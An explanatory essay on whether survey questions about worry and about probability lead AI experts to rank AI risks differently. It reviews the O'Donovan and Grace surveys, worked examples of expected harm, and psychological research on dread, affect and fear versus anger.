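# Does asking AI experts about fear instead of probability change which risks they rank highest?

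## What worry questions and probability questions measure

Claims about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) matter most often come from surveys of AI experts. Survey researchers use the term elicitation for how they draw out people's judgments, including the question wording, answer scale and question order. Some surveyors use worry questions, which ask what respondents fear or find concerning. Others use probability questions, which ask for the numerical probability that a stated harm will happen, usually by a stated date.

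Worry questions and probability questions have produced results that look hard to reconcile. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues found that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk (human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects) as their main worry about AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported that the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similar. O'Donovan and colleagues present their figure as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety, while Grace and colleagues treat theirs as a reminder of how much is at stake.

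The figures are compatible because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. If a hundred researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance and all named disinformation as their main worry, the median would be 5% and the share naming extinction would be zero. It is still unclear why the two methods seem to produce different top risks. The questions may measure different things, the respondents may differ, or respondents' feelings may have changed their judgment.

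### Four kinds of question

"Worry question" is a loose label, and three distinct wordings fall under it.

A felt-worry question measures how the respondent feels. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life "makes you feel" more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. eWeek reported that 47% of AI experts were more excited and 15% more concerned, compared with 11% and 51% of the public. Because the answer weighs two feelings against each other, someone with strong hopes and strong fears may give the same answer as someone with little of either. The question also covers AI as a whole, so the answers cannot be used to rank individual risks.

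Statements that begin "I worry that" are harder to classify. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed with a statement that began this way and said that some members of the public will suffer more from AI than others. In ordinary English, a researcher could agree either because the thought is troubling or because they expect an unequal outcome and disapprove of it.

A deserved-concern question measures how much concern respondents think a risk merits, which may differ from how much they feel, just as an actuary can recommend flood insurance without being afraid of floods. Grace and colleagues presented eleven AI scenarios and, by their own description, asked "how much concern each deserved in the next thirty years". They acknowledge that a scenario might rate highly because it is "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both", and that their data cannot separate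 these reasons. Some respondents may also have taken the question to mean how much more concern a risk deserves than it already receives.

Respondents to a nomination question name only their top worry or top few, so a risk's share of nominations depends on how worrying they find the other risks. The 3% figure comes from one such question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher who takes extinction very seriously but finds disinformation slightly more worrying counts only towards disinformation. So does a colleague who names disinformation and thinks extinction by AI is absurd. A low share of nominations therefore shows that few people put a risk first, but not how many put it second or dismissed it.

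Probability questions don't make harms compete with each other. More than one can happen, so a respondent can give high probabilities to several. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", also counting a comparably lasting and serious disempowerment of humanity. The answer doesn't measure how bad the respondent thinks that outcome would be. Two people can both write 5% even if one thinks extinction is immeasurably worse than any other outcome and the other thinks it is only somewhat worse than a global depression.

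A probability question also needs an outcome that either happens or does not, and many worries lack one. For example, about 5% of the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected concerned hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI. A surveyor would have to invent a threshold for hype before anyone could estimate its probability.

Some survey results that journalists report as alarm belong to none of these kinds. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for a slowdown depends on the benefits researchers expect from AI and whether they think a slowdown would work, as well as on their fear or the odds they give to harm.

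### Three separate claims

The suggestion that "asking about fear changes the answer" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The claim is that worry questions and probability questions put the same risks in a different order. Testing it properly requires asking the same people both kinds of question about the same list of risks, because a comparison between separate surveys mixes the effect of the question with differences between the respondents. For example, O'Donovan and colleagues recruited authors of AI-related preprints in summer 2024, whereas Grace and colleagues contacted authors from six leading AI venues in autumn 2023.

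Such differences can be large even when the question hardly changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a lightly adapted version of the extinction question from the researcher survey. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% among the researchers. The paper gives several likely reasons: the audience had selected itself, the populations differed, the new version included the word "unimpeded", respondents chose from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. It is impossible to tell how much each contributed. But both questions asked for a probability and the answers still differed roughly tenfold, which is a reason for caution about attributing smaller gaps to fear.

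The carry-over claim is that answering a question about fear changes the probabilities a person gives afterwards. The standard test is an experiment that randomly assigns who answers the fear question first. The researcher survey includes a similar experiment. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday AI risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example. Because respondents were assigned at random, comparing the extinction probabilities of the two halves could reveal a carry-over effect. However, the earlier questions asked how much concern the risks deserve, which is a weak substitute for asking people what frightens them.

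The emotion claim is that feeling causes the difference. Psychologists use the word affect for the quick good or bad feeling that something evokes, from mild unease to fear. A person who judges how risky something is by that feeling is using what they call the affect heuristic. A carry-over effect would not establish the emotion claim, because questions about a frightening scenario also make it easier to imagine and may lead respondents to think the surveyor takes it seriously. Either could raise a later probability estimate without changing the respondent's mood. The emotion claim could also be true without a carry-over effect. Someone who answers only a probability question may consult a feeling from the start. Feeling would then shape both kinds of answer, and the two rankings might well agree.

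### How rankings can reverse without emotion

Even if the same people, on the same day, ranked risks clearly differently by worry than by probability, something other than emotion could explain the difference. Suppose a researcher considers three risks from AI over some fixed period. The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Risk | Probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
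|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread fraud | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Large-scale job loss | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all outcomes. Each risk here has only one outcome, so the pandemic's expected harm is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. Fraud ranks first by probability, jobs second and the pandemic last. Ranking by expected harm reverses this order, so the rank correlation between the two is −1, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

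A researcher who worries in proportion to expected harm would therefore name the pandemic when asked a worry question and give fraud the highest number when asked a probability question. Worrying this way is neither irrational nor especially emotional. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises prioritising risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

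Real risks have more than one possible outcome, and unlikely outcomes can account for most of the expected harm. If job loss also carried a separate 1% chance of a social collapse with harm 5,000, that would add 50 to the original expected harm of 40, more than doubling it. But the answer to a single probability question about "large-scale job loss" would rise only from 40% to 41%.

The ranking depends on the estimates used, and the estimate for the rare event is usually the least certain. The pandemic ranks above job loss only if its probability exceeds 0.4%, because at 0.4% its expected harm is 40, the same as that of job loss. Two careful people could easily disagree about whether the probability is above that threshold. They could also disagree about severity, which involves a value judgment because there is no neutral way to weigh deaths, lost income and damaged institutions against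 one another.

### Changes in level and changes in rank

Feeling could also change people's answers without changing the order of the risks. Suppose anxiety doubles the odds a person gives to every harm in the table, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not (90% is odds of 9 to 1). Fraud then rises from 90% to about 95%, job loss from 40% to 57%, and the pandemic from 2% to 3.9%. The expected harm of the pandemic nearly doubles, but both orderings stay the same.

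This changes the level of the estimates, but their ranking changes only if fear raises some much more than others. For the pandemic to overtake job loss on probability alone, fear would have to raise its estimate from 2% to above 40% without changing the estimate for job loss. So evidence that frightened people see more danger everywhere would not show that fear changes which risks they rank highest.

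On short answer scales, a general rise in anxiety can look like a partial change in how risks rank. If a respondent has already given fraud the highest rating of "extreme concern", the rise can increase only their ratings of other risks, so the gap between fraud and those risks narrows or disappears.

### What would count as evidence of affect

Worry can reasonably depend on both probability and severity, so a difference between a worry ranking and a probability ranking is weak evidence about emotion. It is more informative to compare a person's worry ranking with the ranking predicted by their own probability and severity estimates. A researcher whose estimates match the table but who worries most about fraud has departed from that prediction, perhaps because criminals recently cloned a relative's voice and the memory is vivid.

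The comparison has to be within individuals, because group totals can mislead. Suppose three researchers accept the table's figures for fraud and job loss but not for the pandemic. Two of them give the pandemic a 0.2% chance, which makes its expected harm 20, and both name job loss as their main worry. The third gives it a 10% chance, which makes its expected harm 1,000, and names the pandemic. Job loss gets two of the three nominations, although the pandemic has by far the highest average expected harm, at about 347. Someone who saw only the group results might conclude that feeling had distorted the researchers' worries, even though each researcher named the risk with the highest expected harm by their own estimates.

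When a person's worries don't match the harm they expect, some of the mismatch will be noise, because people's numerical estimates are rough. If affect also shapes worry, people should worry more about the risks that evoke worse feelings than expected harm alone would suggest. The evidence for this is stronger if respondents have rated those feelings separately.

The test can also miss a real effect. Suppose a researcher would put the pandemic at 0.3% when calm, an expected harm of 30, but fear has raised the estimate to 2%. The researcher now worries most about the pandemic and also assigns it the highest expected harm, so the two rankings agree even though fear put the pandemic first. Detecting this influence requires an experiment that changes the feeling without changing the information about the risk.

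### What else a worry can express

Answers can also depart from expected harm for non-emotional reasons. O'Donovan and colleagues did not sort their answers with this in mind, but several of the replies they print illustrate possible reasons.

Answers to a worry question can depend on how near a risk is in time. A question about what "most worries you" doesn't specify a date, so a respondent may take it to be about the present. One researcher answered "Fake news and videos being created for social media". This person could accept a substantial chance of something much worse in 2060 and still think the current problem was the right answer.

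Worry can also reflect neglect by others. One respondent wrote, "Security vulnerabilities can be easily exploited and people rarely seem to care," which is partly a complaint about the lack of attention. If two risks have equal expected harm and thousands of people already work on only one of them, it makes sense to worry more about the other.

Personal responsibility may matter more to AI researchers than to most people. Two thirds of those in the survey agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for their systems' effects. A researcher who believes this might worry most about bias in their own system, while judging that someone else's work is more dangerous.

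Finally, a worry can be a moral objection. One respondent named the "Predatory nature of obtaining data for model training", which describes a wrong that is already happening. Its probability is therefore irrelevant, and its seriousness may not depend on how much damage follows. Moral objections are also the hardest reason for worry to separate from affect, because people are often angry about what they think is wrong, and a survey answer alone will not show whether the anger or the principle came first.

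## Theories of how feeling enters risk judgments

Much of the theory about feeling and risk grew out of surveys in the late 1970s, in which psychologists tried to explain why some technologies alarm people more than others that kill far more people. The theories that followed differ on where feeling enters. In some theories, feeling changes the probability a person gives, while in others it changes only how much the person worries. In surveys of AI experts, worry rankings and probability rankings should therefore differ mainly when feeling changes one and not the other.

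### Dread and unknown risk

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues published a study of how people judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. They surveyed Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, along with the members' husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 people across the United States, using almost the same tasks.

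Some respondents ordered the items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest relative to it, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Others scored the benefits to society. Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. The table shows the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013 for two technologies that involve radiation.

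| Characteristic | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Timing of harm | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 4.9 |
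| Deaths at once | one at a time | large numbers | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Dread | can think about it calmly | gut-level dread | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Deadliness of a mishap | certainly not fatal | certainly fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 |

Nuclear power scored 64 for risk and X-rays scored 20. The scores measure relative danger, not worry or probability. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether to think of an ordinary year or the worst one imaginable.

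To combine the nine characteristics into fewer, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and calculated how strongly each pair of characteristics was correlated across the 30 items. In the 2013 data, items with high dread ratings also tended to have high ratings for deadliness (a correlation of 0.75) and low ones for control (−0.70). Risks that seemed unknown to the people exposed also tended to seem unknown to science (0.85). Factor analysis replaces such overlapping ratings with a few combined scores. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 follow-up, used a version that first finds the weighted mix of ratings that captures the most variation between items, then the best further mix that is uncorrelated with it. Rotation then adjusts these two mixes, or factors, so that each characteristic counts heavily towards one and little towards the other, which makes the factors easier to name.

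The researchers named their two factors dread risk and unknown risk. In 1978 dread risk combined catastrophic potential, certain death and gut-level dread, while unknown risk covered harms that were new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood. Later studies added lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits to dread, and in 2013 involuntariness contributed to it too. "Dread" in this research therefore refers to a set of ratings that has changed over time, and only one of them measures a feeling.

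Slovic argued in a 1987 review in *Science* that dread matters more than unknown risk for how dangerous the public thinks something is. If the same holds for AI experts' worries, asking about fear should raise the rank of harms that seem uncontrollable and could kill many people at once, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or the loss of control over an advanced system. It should lower the rank of biased lending decisions, which harm people one at a time and rarely kill. Unknown risk should also raise the rank of new and delayed harms, but by less, and it would do little to separate harms from advanced AI because most of them are new.

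A ranking by expected harm would often look much like a ranking by fear. How deadly a risk is and how many people it kills at once are both aspects of severity, so a calm person who cares about severity would also rank the same risks higher.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made this part of a wider attack on dread research. He argued that most of the dread factor describes how bad the consequences are, and that the factors explain only about a fifth of the variation in individual people's risk ratings. *Rating the Risks* reports that ratings of dread and deadliness, together with respondents' own estimates of deaths, predicted lay risk scores "almost perfectly". But those scores were group averages, and averaging removes most of the disagreement between people. For example, suppose dread accounts for 1 unit of variance in risk ratings and independent personal differences account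 for 4. Dread then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variation in individual ratings. When 75 people's ratings are averaged, the personal variance shrinks to 4/75, or about 0.05, and dread explains 95%.

Sjöberg also suggested that dread may result from perceived risk. Someone who concludes that a technology could kill millions has a reason to dread it, and the correlation would be just as high as if the dread had come first. The nuclear power results in *Rating the Risks* partly support this. Respondents estimated the deaths in an average year and then how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. These beliefs are enough to explain a high risk score without emotion, although fear may have contributed to the beliefs.

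*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1993 analysis by David Holtgrave and Elke Weber, in which adding dread ratings to probabilities and outcomes improved predictions of perceived risk. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish whether dread causes people to perceive more risk. It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to experts, because their risk scores in *Rating the Risks* were unrelated to all nine risk characteristics studied, including dread.

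### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic offers a mechanism that dread research lacked. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, propose that experience gradually attaches good and bad feelings to the images in a person's mind. When the person has to judge a technology, related images come to mind along with those feelings. The person then answers from the overall impression, often without noticing. This is easier than recalling and weighing evidence, so people are likely to rely on the impression most when a question is hard or time is short.

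The theory makes the distinctive prediction that news about a technology's benefits will change opinions about its risks, and vice versa, because people judge both from a single impression. Someone who likes nuclear power will judge its risk low and its benefit high, and someone who dislikes it will do the opposite. If people learn that nuclear power produces cheaper electricity than they thought, their impression improves and they should also judge it safer, although the price of electricity is not evidence about accidents. Slovic and colleagues point out that risk and benefit in the world probably rise together, if they are related at all, because societies tend to ban activities that are dangerous and bring little benefit. An inverse relation between the ratings would therefore have to come from how people form their judgments.

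The 1978 study to which Slovic and colleagues trace this inverse relation is weak support for it. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that neither the original data nor their own showed a significant relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In their data, perceived risk explained just 0.5% of the variation in perceived benefit. This may be because different people scored risks and benefits. The averages should still have shown the inverse relation if everyone had the same feelings about each technology, but they could hide a relation that exists within each person if, for example, some people love motorcycles and others hate them. Better evidence comes from later work, starting with a 1994 study by Ali Alhakami and Slovic, which tied the inverse relation to how much people liked or disliked an activity.

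A wish for consistency could produce the same pattern, even without any particular feeling about AI. A researcher who has just described AI as hugely beneficial may find it awkward to add that it is very dangerous, and may adjust the second answer to fit the first. This could also explain why information about benefits changes risk ratings, if readers adjust their other opinions to match. Slovic and colleagues report that time pressure strengthened the inverse relation, which fits a quick shortcut better than a deliberate effort to be consistent. But people can also make their opinions consistent quickly, so this result does not rule out the consistency explanation.

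If AI experts answer questions about fear and probability using the same impression of each risk, their two rankings should largely agree. But a fear question might make them rely more on that impression. The more the probability question had led them to analyze the risks, the more the rankings would then differ.

A general dislike of AI should mainly raise experts' risk estimates across the board, whereas a bad feeling about one application, such as autonomous weapons, should move that application above others in the ranking.

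According to Slovic and colleagues, people can easily tell whether a probability is good or bad because it lies between 0 and 1 and they know roughly where the middle is. An amount of money or a number of lives often means little by itself. Probability should therefore dominate judgments about outcomes that evoke little emotion, but carry too little weight when the outcome is something like cancer. For AI, this suggests that worry should track probability fairly well among harms that evoke little emotion, such as a slow decline in the quality of search results, and poorly among frightening ones. If so, the two rankings should differ mostly on frightening risks.

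### When worry ignores the odds

Loewenstein and colleagues go further in separating feeling from calculation. They argue that people evaluate a risk by its probability and severity, and also react to it emotionally. The two reactions influence each other but depend on different things, so they can conflict. For example, someone may know that flying is safe and still be terrified of it. When the two conflict, emotion often determines what people do.

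Loewenstein and colleagues focus on the emotions people feel while thinking about a risk, which they distinguish from the feelings people expect to have later, such as regret. A standard calculation can include expected regret as one of the consequences of a decision. Present fear can also respond to things that have no place in the calculation.

Vividness affects how strongly people feel about a risk. Loewenstein and colleagues borrow an example in which "Jack sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident" disturbs people less than a description of a truck crushing Jack's skull, even though Jack dies in both. Fear also tends to rise as a threat gets closer in time, even if its probability and severity have not changed. Personal experience and evolution also influence fear. Humans readily learn to fear snakes and heights, but often feel little about cars or cigarettes while fully accepting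 that they kill.

A person imagining a lottery win pictures much the same thing whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The same should apply to disasters. Fear jumps when a harm goes from impossible to possible, then changes little as the harm becomes more likely. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite a 1998 study in which Sjöberg, the critic of dread research, found that judgments of worry differed from more intellectual judgments of risk.

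Asking AI experts about fear should therefore change how they rank risks. Risks that are easy to picture and already under way, such as scams that use a cloned voice, should rank higher than they would by probability, and gradual or abstract risks should rank lower. Extinction's place is harder to predict. Its small probability should do little to reduce fear, and films have made it easy to picture. But it may seem distant, nobody has experienced it, and people did not evolve to fear software, so a researcher could sincerely give extinction a 5% chance and feel almost no fear.

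This flexibility is a weakness because the theory could explain opposite results. If 3% of researchers name existential risk as their main worry, it can attribute that to the risk's distance, but it could also have attributed 60% to the risk's vividness. The theory becomes testable only if a surveyor measures how vivid and near each risk seems before looking at the ranking. Loewenstein and colleagues recommend that risk researchers routinely record emotional reactions alongside probabilities and outcome values, ideally with physiological measures as well as self-reports.

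They also describe a loop in which fear can make a harm seem more likely and the higher estimate can then increase the fear, and they use it to explain public panics. A fear question that set off even a weak version of this loop would have a carry-over effect, raising any estimates given next.

In his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad the outcome would be and largely disregard how likely it is. This differs from overestimating the risk. A person may know that the chance of a terrorist attack on a particular flight is tiny, give an accurate figure when asked, and still demand protection that would make sense only if the chance were much higher.

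A change in probability can distinguish probability neglect from concern with expected harm. In the earlier invented example, the pandemic had an expected harm of 200 and job loss had 40. Suppose new evidence lowers a researcher's probability for the pandemic from 2% to 0.2%, which cuts its expected harm to 20. Someone who worries in proportion to expected harm should now worry more about job loss. Someone who neglects probability will still worry most about the pandemic, even while correctly giving its probability as 0.2%.

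Sunstein's theory thus predicts that ranking risks by worry would change their order, with the most emotive worst cases at the top almost regardless of their odds. It gives less reason to expect the probability ranking to change, because a probability question directs attention to the odds, which frightened people overlook. Loewenstein and colleagues mention a study of warranty purchases in which buyers similarly considered the chance of a breakdown only when someone gave it to them.

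### Fear and anger

The theories above mostly sort feelings into good and bad. In papers from 2000 and 2001, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that this is too coarse, because fear and anger are both unpleasant but push risk estimates in opposite directions. Fear goes with a sense that events are uncertain and beyond one's control, while anger goes with a sense that what happened is clear and that somebody could have prevented it. They proposed that people carry these outlooks into other judgments, so frightened people see more danger ahead, while angry people are more optimistic and more willing to take risks.

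A simple version of the affect heuristic can't explain this, because it implies that any bad feeling should raise perceived risk. The disagreement matters for surveys because "worry" and "concern" can cover both fear and anger. The researcher who told O'Donovan and colleagues about the "predatory" collection of training data may have been more angry than afraid.

Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that respondents will give harms in general higher probabilities if a survey makes them fearful and lower ones if it makes them angry. Either emotion would shift the overall level of their estimates, but the ranking is likely to change when different risks evoke different emotions. For example, thinking about a system that escapes human control might frighten a researcher and raise their estimate of that risk, while thinking about companies that take artists' work might anger them and lower their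 estimate of further harm from that practice.

The effect could also disappear from the averages. If fear moves half of the respondents from 10% to 15% and anger moves the other half from 10% to 5%, the mean stays at 10% even though everyone changed their answer. If a survey's averages show no carry-over effect, researchers would still need to check the spread of the answers or ask respondents which emotion they felt.

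The theory is more convincing when the emotion comes from something unrelated to the risk, such as a film. Anger about the risk itself may have a different effect. Someone who is furious with an AI company for ignoring safety warnings has learned something about the company, and it would be odd if an accident then seemed less likely to them.

### Error or information

Sunstein argues that how much attention a risk deserves depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm and on the cost of preventing it. But people who feel strong emotion respond to the outcome and hardly at all to its likelihood. When they judge risks this way, they demand too much protection from vivid but unlikely harms and too little from dull, common ones. He concludes that governments should check public fears against expert analysis of costs and benefits.

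Slovic accepts much of the psychology. *The affect heuristic* has a section on how feeling misleads people. Its main example is smoking, which young people start because it is exciting, and they hardly think about the danger until later. But he rejects the premise that likelihood, severity and cost cover everything that matters. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, list considerations that statistical summaries of risk leave out, including whether people accepted the risk voluntarily, whether it threatens future generations and whether those who bear it also receive the benefits. They mention patients with lung cancer who cared as much about the possibility of dying during surgery as about what the operation would add to their life expectancy. That concern is hardly a mistake, but an average number of years gained does not reflect it.

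A supporter of Sunstein can accept all this and still distrust fear. If fairness matters, an analyst can include it explicitly and give it weight. Fear is a poor guide to fairness because it also responds to things that have nothing to do with anyone's values. *Facts vs. Fears* itself notes that a film such as *Jaws* could seriously distort people's judgments of risk, even though a film doesn't change how fair the risk is.

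The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser objects to the idea that emotion supplies raw reactions and reason decides which of them count. In her view, people recognise moral facts partly through emotions such as sympathy and indignation. An analyst who felt nothing for the victims of a risk might never think to consider fairness.

Both sides can draw support from the neurologist Antonio Damasio's studies of patients with damage to the front of the brain. The patients kept their intelligence but lost the normal bodily reaction to a dangerous choice. In a card game, they kept returning to decks that offered large gains and occasional ruinous losses, and often went bankrupt despite understanding the game. Feeling seems to help people act on what they know. However, Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the patients would come out ahead if an experimenter rearranged the decks so that the risky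 ones paid best. Anticipatory fear helped in Damasio's game because the decks that provoked it were also the worse choices.

The dispute also concerns whether the numbers that are supposed to correct the fear are reliable. Slovic and colleagues wrote in 1980 that public fears of nuclear power "should not be viewed as irrational", partly because experts disagreed and had been badly wrong before, as when doctors irradiated enlarged tonsils. They quote the physicist John Holdren, who thought that the tiny accident probabilities from reactor safety analyses were meaningless because the analyses were so likely to contain serious errors. Suppose an analysis puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the calculated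 figure, so people whose fear ignored that figure would miss little. Slovic and colleagues did not conclude that the public was right, though. They thought that the ease of imagining accidents could exaggerate public fears, and that experts could overlook ways for a system to fail.

These arguments apply differently to survey questions about concern and about probability. An unfair or involuntary risk may deserve more concern, so an emotional response to the unfairness can improve an answer about concern. But unfairness does not make the harm more likely, so if indignation leads a researcher to raise their estimate of the probability of extinction, the estimate becomes less accurate, even if Roeser is right about what people can learn from emotions.

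Feelings can still be informative about probability when they draw on experience. An engineer who has watched many systems fail may feel uneasy about a new one before being able to say why, and that unease is evidence that it might fail. *The affect heuristic* similarly argues that feelings guide decisions well when past experience lets people anticipate the consequences. AI researchers have that kind of experience with software bugs and misbehaving models, but not with extinction.

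## Experiments on feeling and question wording

In most of the experiments that bear on these theories, researchers asked students or members of the public about risks such as disease, terrorism and nuclear power. In some, they changed how people felt before asking for estimates. In others, they kept the risk the same and changed the wording of the question or the answer scale.

### Sad stories and unrelated deaths

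Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, described risk perception as an ideal area for studying how emotion fits into theories of thinking. Two years later they published four studies in which students read a short newspaper-style story and then estimated how often various misfortunes occur, including how many people die each year from different causes. Some stories described a single death, from leukaemia or a fire, for example. One death is almost no evidence about national totals, so the students had little reason to revise their estimates.

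Students who had read about a death gave higher estimates for many different risks. Johnson and Tversky found that the increase was no larger for risks similar to the one in the story, although they had expected a story about leukaemia to raise estimates most for leukaemia, somewhat less for other cancers and hardly at all for accidents. A cheerful story lowered estimates for risks in general by a comparable amount.

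The leukaemia story raised people's estimates generally, which suggests that it worked by changing their mood. If it had worked by making leukaemia easier to picture, estimates for leukaemia should have risen most. The general rise also suggests that mood changes how high people's estimates are more than how they rank the risks.

In 2000 the psychologists David DeSteno, Richard Petty and colleagues made students sad or angry and then asked about sad events, such as orphans going hungry, and infuriating ones, such as dealers knowingly selling faulty cars. Sad students gave higher estimates for the sad events, and angry students for the infuriating ones. This effect is more selective than the one Johnson and Tversky found, but it need not contradict their result. They asked mostly about causes of death, which are all sad, so an effect specific to sadness would have looked general.

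A selective effect like this could change how experts rank AI risks. For example, a frightening opening question might lead them to rank loss of control over AI above the misuse of artists' work.

### Fear and anger after September 11

In November 2001, two months after the attacks on the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, Lerner, Fischhoff and two colleagues tested Lerner and Keltner's claim that fear and anger push estimates in opposite directions. They ran the experiment inside a national survey of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Some participants wrote about what frightened them most about the attacks, and others about what angered them most. Each group then saw real news coverage chosen to strengthen the emotion it had written about, and gave probabilities for eight risk-related events, as Fischhoff describes in a further analysis of the survey. In their account in *Security Perception*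 (2008), the researchers explain that they chose the coverage through pilot tests. They wanted to know whether their laboratory results would hold for people who already had strong feelings and plenty of information about the subject.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* found that fear raised people's risk estimates and anger lowered them. It found the same pattern when comparing people by the fear and anger they already felt.

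This experiment is unusually close to a survey that asks about fear before probability, because its writing task resembles the question in which O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most. But participants also saw upsetting news coverage, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of a question alone. Its main finding, like Johnson and Tversky's, also concerns how high the estimates were, not how the risks ranked.

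Men gave lower risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60–80% of that gap in a statistical adjustment that compared men and women who reported similar feelings. The adjustment would also shrink the gap if believing in a higher risk had caused the fear, so this part of the study is weaker evidence than the randomised part.

The survey also shows a wording effect that has little to do with fear. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. In a representative sample, the average of people's own risks should equal the average American's risk, so the two figures can't both be right. Both were far too high, since even 20% would have meant 57 million people directly affected within a year in a country of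 about 285 million.

Questions about AI have a similar ambiguity. An AI researcher with a secure job may expect large-scale job loss but not count it among their personal worries, whereas extinction would affect them along with everyone else. Respondents could therefore rank extinction above job loss when a survey asks "what worries you" and job loss first when it asks about society, even if their feelings are the same in both cases.

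### One-sided information about a technology

*The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane, 2000) reports two experiments. In one, people rated the risks and benefits of various hazards. The inverse relation between the two ratings grew stronger under time pressure, which is the result that Slovic and colleagues cite.

In the other experiment, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each technology had four texts, which stressed high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. Participants rated both risk and benefit before and after reading. Because each text covered only one of the two, any change in the other rating had to come from the reader. Readers who learned that a technology was more beneficial than they had thought also tended to judge it safer, and those who learned that it was riskier tended to judge it less beneficial.

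*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment in two larger studies. It gives the original correlation between risk and benefit judgments as −0.74, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to −0.30. About twelve data points would produce an interval that wide, and the original experiment had twelve group averages, from four texts on each of three technologies. The original correlation was therefore probably between group averages, and such a correlation can be much stronger than the one within individuals.

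Efendic and colleagues still found a strong negative relation for all three technologies, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier, although the affect heuristic predicts that it should. Perhaps learning that a technology is not very useful disappoints people too little to change how they feel about it. Or perhaps some of the other effects came from inference instead of feeling, for example if readers assumed that nobody would keep using a dangerous technology unless it was safer than its reputation.

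Information about one technology can change a ranking more easily than a general change in mood can. A researcher who has just read about AI designing a promising antibiotic might rate AI in biology as safer, although the same capability could help someone design a pathogen. Finucane's participants rated "risk", which can include severity, so their answers don't show that numerical probabilities would have changed as much.

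### Prices for avoiding a shock

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) tested whether people attend less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feeling. In one experiment, students chose between $50 in cash and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 70% chose the cash. When they had only a 1% chance of winning the prize they chose, 65% chose the kiss.

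Another experiment used unpleasant outcomes. Participants imagined a 1% or 99% chance of either losing $20 or getting a painful but harmless electric shock, and named the most they would pay to avoid it. These were the typical prices.

| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

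At a 1% chance, the shock seemed seven times as bad as losing the money. At 99%, losing the money seemed almost twice as bad as the shock. Someone who weighs severity by probability can't reverse the order this way, because changing both probabilities by the same amount affects both outcomes equally. Standard theories of choice, including those that allow people to misjudge small probabilities, make the same assumption. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that it fails when outcomes differ in how much feeling they arouse.

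In this experiment, feeling did change which of two harms ranked higher. Because participants were told the probability, the experiment tested how people use a probability, not whether feeling alters the probabilities they give. The result fits Sunstein's account better than the theory that fear makes harms seem more likely.

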